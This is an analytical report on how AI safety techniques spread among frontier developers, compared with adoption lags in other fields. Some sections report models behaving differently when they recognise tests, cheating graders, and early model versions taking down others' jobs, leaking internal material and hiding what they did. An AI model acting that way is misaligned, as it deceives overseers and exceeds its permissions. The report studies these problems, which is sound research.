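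Published rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on what the auditor counts. The June figure below comes from a company blog that summarised the system card for that month's models (Digital Applied, 2026). The last row comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Anthropic's scores.

| Model | What counts as awareness | Rate |
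|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model calls out the test or refuses to answer | About 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs in a test conversation | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spoken or internal signs in a single turn of a test | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs in a single turn of real coding work at Anthropic | About 0.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hidden awareness of grading, in training episodes where cheating the grader was a high risk | About 24% |
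| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs in a test that the awareness shaped a choice | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% |

The 13% and 43% figures measure different things, so the rise between them doesn't show a trend. The four models in the last row are measured on the same scale, and Mythos 5.2 has the highest rate among them. For Mythos Preview, the rate for conversations is almost four times the rate for turns, because one aware turn is enough to count a whole conversation. The same model showed awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real work, which suggests that the tests still look different from ordinary use. Anthropic cautions that the rate might be higher in real work where the stakes are high.

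A rate of test awareness also doesn't show whether awareness makes behaviour better or worse. Anthropic suppressed three directions related to test awareness in Mythos Preview and found moderate increases in misconduct, mostly in the model's willingness to help with misuse. The model still did better than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect, even though that model has the highest measured awareness.

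One outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. It also measures the effect of telling a model about a test, not how often the model works it out unaided. But the method needs no access to a model's internals, so any customer could repeat it.

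### Other developers and the case for simpler tools

OpenAI has developed many of the same tools. In June 2024 it reported training a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and a year later its researchers used the technique to study why training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others. Both were research projects rather than checks before a particular release. To check the alignment of its reasoning models, OpenAI has relied more on monitoring their written chains of thought. This is easier than interpreting activations, but it can miss awareness that a model never writes down.

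Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, the same month that Marks's team published its experiment. It had found that simple probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. In January 2026, DeepMind researchers reported that their work on probes had informed misuse detectors in public versions of Gemini. Researchers had described such probes by 2016, so this older technique took about nine years to be used for detecting misuse in Gemini.

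These detectors, which are in production use, look for dangerous requests from users, whereas an alignment audit looks for problems in the model itself. This difference helps explain how two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. A developer that wants to catch requests about cyberattacks can collect the thousands of labelled examples that a probe needs. Anthropic's first step with Sonnet 4.5 was to find out what had changed during training without knowing in advance what to look for, which a probe cannot do. For the later steps, a direction taken from a few contrasting prompts could often replace an autoencoder feature, and all three directions that Anthropic suppressed in Mythos Preview came from contrasting prompts.

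In September 2025, Anthropic described its audit as the first, and it knew of no earlier one at another developer. The audits described here that have published dates and results all come from Anthropic, so they don't measure how long the practice takes to reach a second developer.

### Has an audit changed a release decision?

The Sonnet 4.5 audit took place before release, but it is less clear whether it influenced the release decision. Anthropic explains its choice of safeguards by comparing the model's dangerous capabilities with those of earlier models, without mentioning the interpretability findings. It does say that the testing in the system card as a whole informed the deployment. Counting September 2025 as the first production use therefore gives Anthropic some benefit of the doubt. The company called the audit an initial effort and recommended that such audits become standard in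 pre-release testing.

Interpretability had its clearest formal role in February 2026, when Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide staff use for 24 hours while teams looked for signs that the model might act against the company. One of about a dozen checks used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. Research leaders reviewed the combined findings and allowed internal use to begin on 24 February.

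The check could have blocked the model, but it missed the worst problems. Early versions later took down other people's evaluation jobs, published internal material, and in rare cases hid what they had done. Anthropic found this by monitoring internal use, and said the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested helps little if the tests leave out the situations in which it misbehaves. The company still judged the review worthwhile and promised to repeat it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review process before internal deployment, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

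In April, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its skill at cyberattacks, though it called the model its best aligned to date. Later in the year, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour in tests. In each case, models' behaviour or capabilities mattered more than evidence from their activations.

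Audits have had more influence on training. During the development of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features representing deception, cheating and similar concepts in samples from the model's reinforcement learning, and reviewed episodes in which they were unusually active. In one, a faulty exercise required the model to delete files but gave it no tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Rewarding that solution might have taught the model to ignore restrictions it recognised. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed problems found through this monitoring, but never used the features as a training signal. Training a model to suppress these features could teach it to hide a problem instead of removing it.

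Anthropic has continued the practice. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 14 months after the first audit (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card still has a section on the model's internals, along with a test for goal-guarding, in which a model tries to stop training from changing its goals (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

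## Did other developers follow, and did the practices last?

Anthropic is the only developer known to have audited a model's internals before release. The other three techniques have spread to most of its rivals, and there is no sign that any developer has abandoned them. Capability testing came with pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, but by mid-2026 four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped theirs.

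### Which developers use each technique

Each date in the table is the month by which public documents show a technique in use on a generally available model, so the developer may have started earlier. "None found" means that the search found no public document from the developer describing the practice, but the developer may use it without documenting it publicly.

| | RLHF | Constitution-based training | Capability testing before release | Interpretability-based audit |
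|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | March 2023 (rule-based rewards for GPT-4) | March 2023 (GPT-4) | None found |
| Anthropic | March 2023 (Claude) | March 2023 (Claude) | March 2023 (ARC's tests of an early Claude) | September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google DeepMind | December 2023 (Gemini 1.0) | December 2023 (Gemini 1.0) | December 2023 (Gemini 1.0) | None found |
| Meta | July 2023 (Llama 2) | None found | July 2023 (Llama 2) | None found |
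| xAI | December 2023 (Grok-1; human feedback, exact method unstated) | None found | August 2025 (Grok 4; results published after release) | None found |
| DeepSeek | May 2024 (DeepSeek-V2) | December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | None found | None found |

Some entries are much stronger evidence than others. Google's report on Gemini 1.0 describes a training recipe loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, in which a model revised answers and chose between them using versions of Google's content policy. This means a second company took up Anthropic's published method after 12 months at most, not the 24 suggested by DeepSeek's case. Meta tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce weapons, but reported little beyond calling the findings marginal. xAI published its test results for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model, so they don't show that it ran the tests before release.

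The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). On risk assessment, the experts gave C+ to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, D+ to Meta, D− to xAI and F to DeepSeek. They also found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. If so, xAI's tests may not count as production use. Low grades may partly reflect a lack of information from the companies, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine completed the institute's survey, and that xAI and DeepSeek did not.

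The next table gives the number of months from publication to first use, and from publication to use by other companies. The row for constitution-based training leaves out OpenAI's rule-based rewards because there is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic's paper.

| Technique and starting publication | First developer | Second developer | Third developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, from September 2020 (convincing summaries) | OpenAI, 26 | Anthropic, 30 | Meta, 34 |
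| Constitution-based training, from December 2022 | Anthropic, 3 | Google DeepMind, 12 | DeepSeek, 24 |
| Capability testing, from May 2023 | OpenAI, −2 | Anthropic, −2 | Meta, 2 |
| Interpretability-based audits, from March 2025 | Anthropic, 6 | None found after 20 | None found after 20 |

RLHF took more than two years to reach OpenAI's own products, but Anthropic released a model trained with it only 4 months after ChatGPT, and Meta did so after 8. Constitution-based training reached Anthropic's product almost immediately, then spread to other developers more slowly. A developer's delay in using its own method therefore doesn't predict that others will be slow to copy it. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had published its method and shown that the public wanted the result, which removed much of the risk for developers that followed.

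The adoption dates also depend on the companies' ages. xAI and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, so they could hardly have been early adopters. Audits are recent too, since Anthropic did its first only 14 months before the start of December 2026, but they have also spread more slowly than the other techniques did. Fourteen months after each technique was first used, five of the six developers were using some form of human feedback, four were testing for dangerous capabilities, three were using constitution-based training and one was using audits. A lack of expertise can't fully explain the slower spread, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both employ interpretability researchers.

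### Companies using their own research

The first company to use each of the four techniques had staff among the people who published it. The short lags for constitution-based training and audits therefore don't show how quickly a developer adopts a good idea from someone else's paper.

Developers don't always quickly adopt research they helped produce, though. DeepMind staff co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, but the first entry for RLHF in a Google product comes 78 months later. DeepMind had a suitable system before then. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback and a list of written rules, but didn't release it to the public. OpenAI therefore led in products partly because it was willing to release one.

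Some of what looks like copying between developers happened because researchers changed companies. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers behind RLHF while at OpenAI, and Tom Brown co-wrote the first two. Both helped to found Anthropic in 2021, as did Chris Olah, who had led the 2020 study of circuits at OpenAI. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Anthropic published its own research on an assistant trained with RLHF. The 4-month gap between the releases of ChatGPT and Claude therefore doesn't show how long Anthropic took to learn the method, which its founders had brought with them.

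Other researchers made similar moves. Geoffrey Irving worked on OpenAI's 2019 language experiments, then on Sparrow at DeepMind. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, later helped lead alignment research at OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in May 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the outside group that tested GPT-4. People like these bring practical knowledge that papers often leave out, such as how to supervise labellers or notice that a reward model is going wrong.

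But researchers who change companies don't always bring a practice with them. Neel Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic before leading the team at Google DeepMind that gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Meta and DeepSeek are better evidence that publication can spread a technique, because neither had a comparable group of founders from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta trained Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons and explained its method in detail, citing earlier papers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

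### Research from outside the companies

A dataset compiled in 2026 gives some idea of how much safety research comes from frontier developers. It covers 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of the field. Developers took part in 36% of the 465 contributions with known author affiliations. Among the 98 of these that were highly cited, with at least 45.8 citations per year since publication (the cutoff for the top quarter), they took part in 52%.

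These percentages imply that about 51 of the 169 contributions involving a developer (30%) were highly cited, compared with 47 of the other 296 (16%). The rates are rough because some contributions had no citation count. Even so, developers clearly have a larger share of the highly cited work than of the total, although outsiders working without them produce almost half of the highly cited work.

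Citations don't show whether a developer adopted a technique by using it on a product, which the dataset doesn't record. They show only that other researchers mentioned a paper. A well-known company's papers may also attract citations because of its name, and the dataset credits a developer with any paper that has at least one of its employees as an author. The results also depend on which publications the dataset includes. Delaney, Guest and Williams acknowledged a similar limitation in their earlier survey of three companies, after a reader found that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period.

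The dataset is more useful for testing whether outsiders lack the models they need. A language model scored 477 of the contributions on how much their central result depended on frontier capabilities. It judged that only 13 (2.7%) could not have been established without a frontier model, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment. About 64% of the contributions needed no model or only a weaker one, as did 86.5% of those in interpretability. Outsiders can therefore develop most kinds of technique, though they may still need a developer's help to show that a technique works on the latest product.

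Developers have taken up at least one important training method from a university. In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Because the ideal model under RLHF reweights each answer by e^(r/β), the change in an answer's probability reveals its reward r, apart from a constant. Rafailov's team put this into the usual loss for a reward model:

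loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

The constant cancels because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's. The difference is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted 80% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. The developer can adjust the language model directly to reduce the loss.

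DeepSeek reported using DPO in January 2024, 8 months after the paper, and Meta used it for Llama 3 that April, after 11 months. That is slightly faster than Google's adoption of Constitutional AI, so a technique doesn't have to come from a frontier developer to spread quickly. But DPO made post-training simpler, so its adoption is little evidence of how quickly outside techniques that add work would spread.

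Outside findings about particular models have had less visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company attributed to the finding. This count would include faults that companies fixed without saying so, so it may overstate how often they failed to act, but it shows how rarely an outsider can confirm that a warning changed anything.

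### How written safety policies spread

Frontier safety policies also began as an idea from outside the developers. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. OpenAI followed after 3 months and Google DeepMind after 8. By December 2025, twelve companies had policies, and METR compared their contents.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
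|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out full capabilities | 7 |

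Every company with a policy promised safeguards and some form of oversight, but fewer explained what would make them halt a release or development. Only six policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. xAI had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, and DeepSeek had no policy.

The count also doesn't show how much the policies differ in strength. METR noted that the policies of Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. A policy with a vague condition for halting also counts the same as one with a strict condition. The spread of policies shows that companies accepted a common format, but it is weaker evidence that they accepted the same limits.

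### The retreat from promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the six companies with the fullest policies, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made their commitments depend on what competitors do. Of the eight companies also graded in the report's previous edition, four received a lower overall grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved.

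Axios pointed out that the institute has long pushed for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several members of the panel share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the companies' policies.

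Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, and has explained the reversal at length. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had been slow to act and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might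 be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights to be "currently not possible".

These reasons stem from a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while the rest continue, it may lose its influence and leave less careful companies in front. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

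They also show that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

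The 2026 revision kept existing safeguards in place, including the protections Anthropic had first applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic credits the earlier policy with pushing it to develop those protections. But the revision changed protection against theft by hostile states from a commitment for more capable models to a recommendation for the industry. It also replaced the next threshold for AI research, which had applied to a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold applies to a model that could fit two years of earlier AI progress into one.

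In return, Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also said it would try to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and think openness about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still expect the change to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also argue that a company facing a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

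The last argument is hard to rebut if Anthropic's diagnosis is right. Competition may explain why the company couldn't keep its pledge alone, but it faced the same competition when it made the pledge in 2023. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the hardest commitments would have applied, so nobody found out whether it would keep them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to 8 July 2026. The first lasted almost 13 months, while five were issued in or after February 2026. Frequent revision doesn't necessarily weaken a policy, since one written for chatbots needs changes to cover agents. But anyone who cites such a policy as evidence of a practice now has to give the version as well as the company.

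A company can also act more cautiously than its weakened promises suggest. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026. Two months later, OpenAI, one of the companies accused of retreating, paused some of its internal work on Astra because of a capability test.

### When a practice stays the same but models change

Testing can become less adequate even if no company cuts back on it. This concern underlies *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates frontier models. The institute concluded that recent progress in AI capabilities had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing AI systems. It was especially concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

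The statement is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it draws on three years of testing and research with developers. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 is a good example of the problem. It happened during a capability test and mostly involved a model never meant for release.

The AI Security Institute wants to work with developers on new technical practices that could later inform formal standards. It does not seek to impose requirements, so these practices too will depend at first on companies choosing to adopt them.

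## How do these delays compare with those in other fields?

On roughly comparable measures, AI safety techniques reached products several times faster than new technologies did in software engineering, manufacturing and medicine. They took about as long as techniques that improve an AI model's performance. Comparing the AI figures with the best-known number from other fields, 17 years, would be misleading because that number comes from studies that measured different things.

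### Software and manufacturing

In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle used 14 case studies, including Unix and structured programming, to trace how software technologies pass from basic research to popularisation. Pfleeger (1999) reports their results in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*. Redwine and Riddle measured the time from concept formulation, when researchers begin to converge on a set of ideas, to the point when a technology was ready for popularisation. This took a mean of 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23. Developed technologies took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available.

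These averages are less reliable than they look. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) lists the stage each technology had reached by 1985, and only six of the 14 had reached popularisation. An average of only the finished cases would leave out the slowest technologies, and the same would be true for AI safety techniques. Redwine and Riddle themselves thought they had too few cases to establish a typical time.

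Later writers also count from different stages. Shaw, in *What makes good research in software engineering?*, counts from concept formulation, while Locklear in one passage counts from basic research. The choice greatly affects the result for software architecture, the study of how large programs are organised. Shaw and Clements (2006), in *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, date its basic research from 1985, its concept formulation from 1992 and its popularisation from 2000, and conclude that it matured "pretty much right on schedule". That holds if we count from 1985, which gives 15 years. Counting from 1992 gives 8 years, less than any of Redwine and Riddle's cases.

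Manufacturing companies moved faster, though the delay was measured over a shorter part of the process. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked 76 large American firms about products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. For these, the average time from the academic finding to the first commercial use was about 7 years. If an innovation needed several findings, Mansfield counted from the last one, so the figure excludes the time between the earlier findings and the last.

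Mansfield also excluded research more than 15 years old, which shortens the average. The effect may be small, because an earlier study without that limit found an average of 7.2 years. Delays were longer at bigger firms, by about four and a half months for each extra billion dollars of annual sales.

Companies hear of new research well before they sell anything based on it. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, studied citations by 200 American firms between 1981 and 1999. The most common delay was 3 years for a university's paper, 3.3 years for another firm's and 1.8 years for the firm's own. Although a citation doesn't show that a firm used the work, the shorter delay for a firm's own research fits the AI cases, in which the first company to use each technique had helped to develop it.

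### Why medicine's 17 years is unreliable

The medical figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren. For each of nine procedures, they divided the then-current rate of use by the number of years since the procedure's landmark study. Mammography had reached 70.4% after about 15 years, or 4.7 percentage points a year. Flu vaccination had reached 55% after about 29 years, or 1.9 points a year. The average for all nine was 3.2 points a year, and at that rate a procedure would take 50 / 3.2, or 15.6 years, to reach 50% use.

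This calculation assumes that use grows in a straight line from zero. Balas and Boren then subtracted 6.3 years, the minimum time they thought evidence needed to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for putting it into practice. They combined this with other studies' estimates for the earlier stages to get 17 years.

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that they seldom measured the time between the same two points. Some measured the time from publication to a clinical guideline, others from the first human tests of a drug to its approval, and others from a study's ethical approval to its publication. Only Balas and Boren's paper measured the time until research was used in practice.

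Adding averages from such different studies carries each study's errors into the total. One study that Balas and Boren relied on found a delay of 6 to 13 years, and they used the low end. Morris and colleagues calculate that using the whole range would give a total of 17 to 23 years. An average also doesn't show how much the cases differ. In one British study, the median time from publication to guideline was 8 years, but individual papers took from 0 to 49 years.

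Two other studies also arrived at 17 years, but their agreement is weaker evidence for the figure than it appears. One traced the research behind advances in newborn care through four generations of citations, and the other gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suggest that records and memories may not go back much further than that, which would cap all such estimates.

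Researchers still repeat the 17-year figure despite this criticism. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) found that 77 of 135 recent papers citing Balas and Boren repeated it. *Does It Really Take 17 Years* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a new measurement of part of the delay, from trial results to the first guideline that uses them. The study will apply Kaplan–Meier estimates to 159 reports of trials of anaemia drugs in patients with kidney disease. A guideline has already used all 159, so this first sample has the same weakness as the four AI techniques in that it contains only successes.

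### Matching like with like

A fair comparison needs start and end points that correspond. The closest matches are these:

| Stretch | Other field | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Workable concept to readiness for wide use | Software: 17 years on average, 11 at best | RLHF, from the 2017 games paper to ChatGPT: 5.4 years |
| University research to a company's product | Manufacturing: about 7 years | Direct preference optimisation, from Stanford to DeepSeek: 8 months |
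| Strong published evidence to 50% use | Medicine: 15.6 years | RLHF, from the 2020 summaries to the third of six frontier developers: 2.8 years |

AI is faster in every row, but none of the comparisons is exact. RLHF took about ten years if counted from its forerunners in 2012, which is close to the fastest software case. Direct preference optimisation is a single example, and it made training simpler. The last row compares the time taken to reach half of six companies with the time taken to reach half of all eligible patients. A new medical procedure spreads only as thousands of doctors change their habits, while a frontier developer can change what millions of users receive by altering how it trains one model.

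Interpretability-based audits may yet prove slow by any standard, with no known second user nearly seven years after the study of circuits.

AI's delays are shorter than medicine's partly because a developer can put a new training method it has invented into a product without anything comparable to a clinical trial, and no regulator has to approve the method first. In one of the American studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, drugs took an average of 7.5 years to get from the first clinical tests to marketing approval. Those years of trials produce evidence about safety and effectiveness, so a shorter delay is not always better.

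### What shortened the wait for COVID-19 vaccines

A vaccine normally takes a decade or more to develop. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that scientists shared the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and that at least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation by the end of the year. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised their vaccine's design on 13 January. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

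Much of the work predated the virus. Researchers had already studied vaccines against related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS. Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions into cells, and *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* traces the vaccine's success to decades of research on stabilising mRNA and on the fatty particles that enclose it. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* describes how investors supported Moderna and its rival BioNTech for about ten years before either had a product on the market. The delay was therefore under a year counting from the virus's genetic sequence, about ten years from the companies' founding, and decades from the underlying science.

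Vaccine developers saved more time by running stages in parallel. *Coronavirus vaccine development* describes trials that merged two phases into one and candidates that entered human trials before animal results were available. Manufacturers built capacity before they knew whether their vaccines would work.

Money made these risks possible. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) notes that about 90% of vaccine candidates usually fail. Companies therefore prefer to see the results of one stage before they pay for the next, and public funding reduced their cost of starting the next stage early. More resources can also shorten the queues for funding decisions and ethical review. Some of the money was probably wasted, and the later review *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports widespread concern about this.

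AI companies already had similar advantages when they adopted safety techniques. They could build on earlier systems and pay for labour and computing. OpenAI also ran research and sales in parallel when it developed InstructGPT.

The vaccine makers' methods would have helped interpretability less, because its longest delay came from a gap in basic research. The equivalent research for vaccines took decades, and emergency funding in 2020 helped only because others had already paid for that research.

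### Is safety research slower than other AI research?

Comparing AI with medicine can't settle whether developers neglect safety research, since everything in AI might move quickly. A better control is a set of techniques that the same companies adopted to make their models more capable or cheaper to run. Four have reasonably clear dates:

- The transformer is the network design behind almost all current language models. It lets a model relate each token in a text directly to the others.
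- A mixture of experts divides parts of a network into many sections and uses only a few of them for each token, so a larger model needs little extra computation.
- Grouped-query attention reduces the memory that a transformer needs while it writes.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a cheaper relative of PPO, the algorithm in RLHF. It compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question, which removes the need for a separate network to predict the score.

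| Technique | First publication | Use in a product | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | 28 |
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's API, June 2020 | 36 |
| Mixture of experts in large language networks | Google, January 2017 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 85 |
| Grouped-query attention | Google, May 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 |
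| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 |

As with the safety techniques, first use may have come before the first disclosure. This is a particular risk for mixture of experts, because Google has published little about how many of its products are designed.

The delays range from 2 to 85 months, as wide a range as for safety techniques. The transformer's first paper already showed good results on translation, so the fairest comparison is with RLHF, counted from its first convincing summaries. RLHF took 26 months from that point to reach a product, and the transformer took 28. Constitution-based training and GRPO changed only post-training, and each reached its inventor's product in 3 months.

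How quickly developers adopt a change appears to depend more on its size than on whether its purpose is safety. A new network design usually requires a company to pre-train a model from scratch, which is expensive and rarely done. A new post-training method can go into the next version of an existing model. Grouped-query attention was adopted quickly partly because it modified an older, simpler design from 2019. The delay to Llama 2 is 44 months if counted from that earlier design.

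On this evidence, the safety techniques that developers adopted took about as long to reach them as other AI techniques did. The sample is far too small to rule out a moderate difference, and both groups include only techniques that succeeded. RLHF and constitution-based training also improve a product in ways that customers notice, so they are not purely safety techniques. Capability tests and audits are closer to being purely about safety, but they have no obvious counterpart in the table because they don't have to change the model.

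A lag that is normal for AI can still be too long, because the models change in the meantime. A disease is usually the same even when its treatment arrives 17 years late, but a safety technique that arrives two years late has to be applied to more capable models, which may recognise tests or work unsupervised in ways that earlier models could not.

### Five routes into a company

Research can also spread slowly because nobody brings it to the people who could use it. Pfleeger's review describes five ways a technology reaches an organisation, four from one earlier study and the fifth from Marvin Zelkowitz's work on NASA.

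| Route | How the technology arrives | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Someone who knows it persuades or joins the organisation | RLHF at Anthropic |
| Publications | Staff read about it and try it | Constitution-based training at Google DeepMind and DeepSeek |
| Packaged tools | It comes in a form that is easy to use | No clear example among the four |
| Vendors | An existing supplier promotes it | No clear example among the four |
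| Rules | A customer, standard or law requires it | Capability testing under the European Union's AI Act |

Personal contact was the most common and most effective of the first four routes. RLHF reached Anthropic this way, through the company's founders, but it reached Meta mainly through publications. Scale AI supplied OpenAI with human feedback, which is part of a vendor's role, but OpenAI already had the method.

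Constitution-based training spread through published work. Neither Google DeepMind nor DeepSeek had a known group of former Anthropic staff to explain it, which may be one reason it took longer than RLHF to spread from its first developer to its second.

Capability testing also reached developers through people, since a former OpenAI researcher had founded the group that tested GPT-4. Rules came later, and Pfleeger associates them with the most reluctant adopters, who wait until a technology is proven or someone compels them to use it. xAI published its first test results in August 2025, the month the European duty took effect, though the timing alone doesn't show that xAI published because of the law.

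Interpretability also reached Anthropic through people, but the audits that grew out of it have not reached a second developer by any of the five routes. Part of the reason may be that any company copying the audits would have to train its own tools and learn to interpret the results. Pfleeger cites a survey of 608 organisations in which good tools and support helped companies to adopt new programming languages, because staff had less to learn.

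## Do developers adopt what works or what suits their business?

Product benefit, cost and reputation explain the spread of the four techniques better than independent evidence that they reduce risk. Neither explanation fits interpretability-based audits well, and some developers have recently accepted costs that are hard to explain by business interest alone.

### Two hypotheses that can fail

The merit hypothesis is that developers adopt a technique once people with no stake in it have shown that it reduces risk. It is wrong if companies adopt techniques without such evidence or ignore techniques that have it. The convenience hypothesis is that developers adopt a technique when it improves the product, costs little, helps the company's reputation or helps the company comply with the law. It is wrong if companies adopt an expensive technique that has none of the other benefits.

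| | Suits the business | Does not suit the business |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence of reduced risk | Both predict adoption | Only merit predicts adoption |
| No such evidence | Only convenience predicts adoption | Neither predicts adoption |

When a technique clearly works and clearly sells, its adoption can't show whether developers chose it because it works or because it suits their business. Reputation should count as a business benefit only where a company could have expected the gain to exceed the cost. Almost any costly act might impress somebody, so without this limit, no evidence could count against the hypothesis that developers adopt what suits their business.

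### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to use a safety technique. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separates three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

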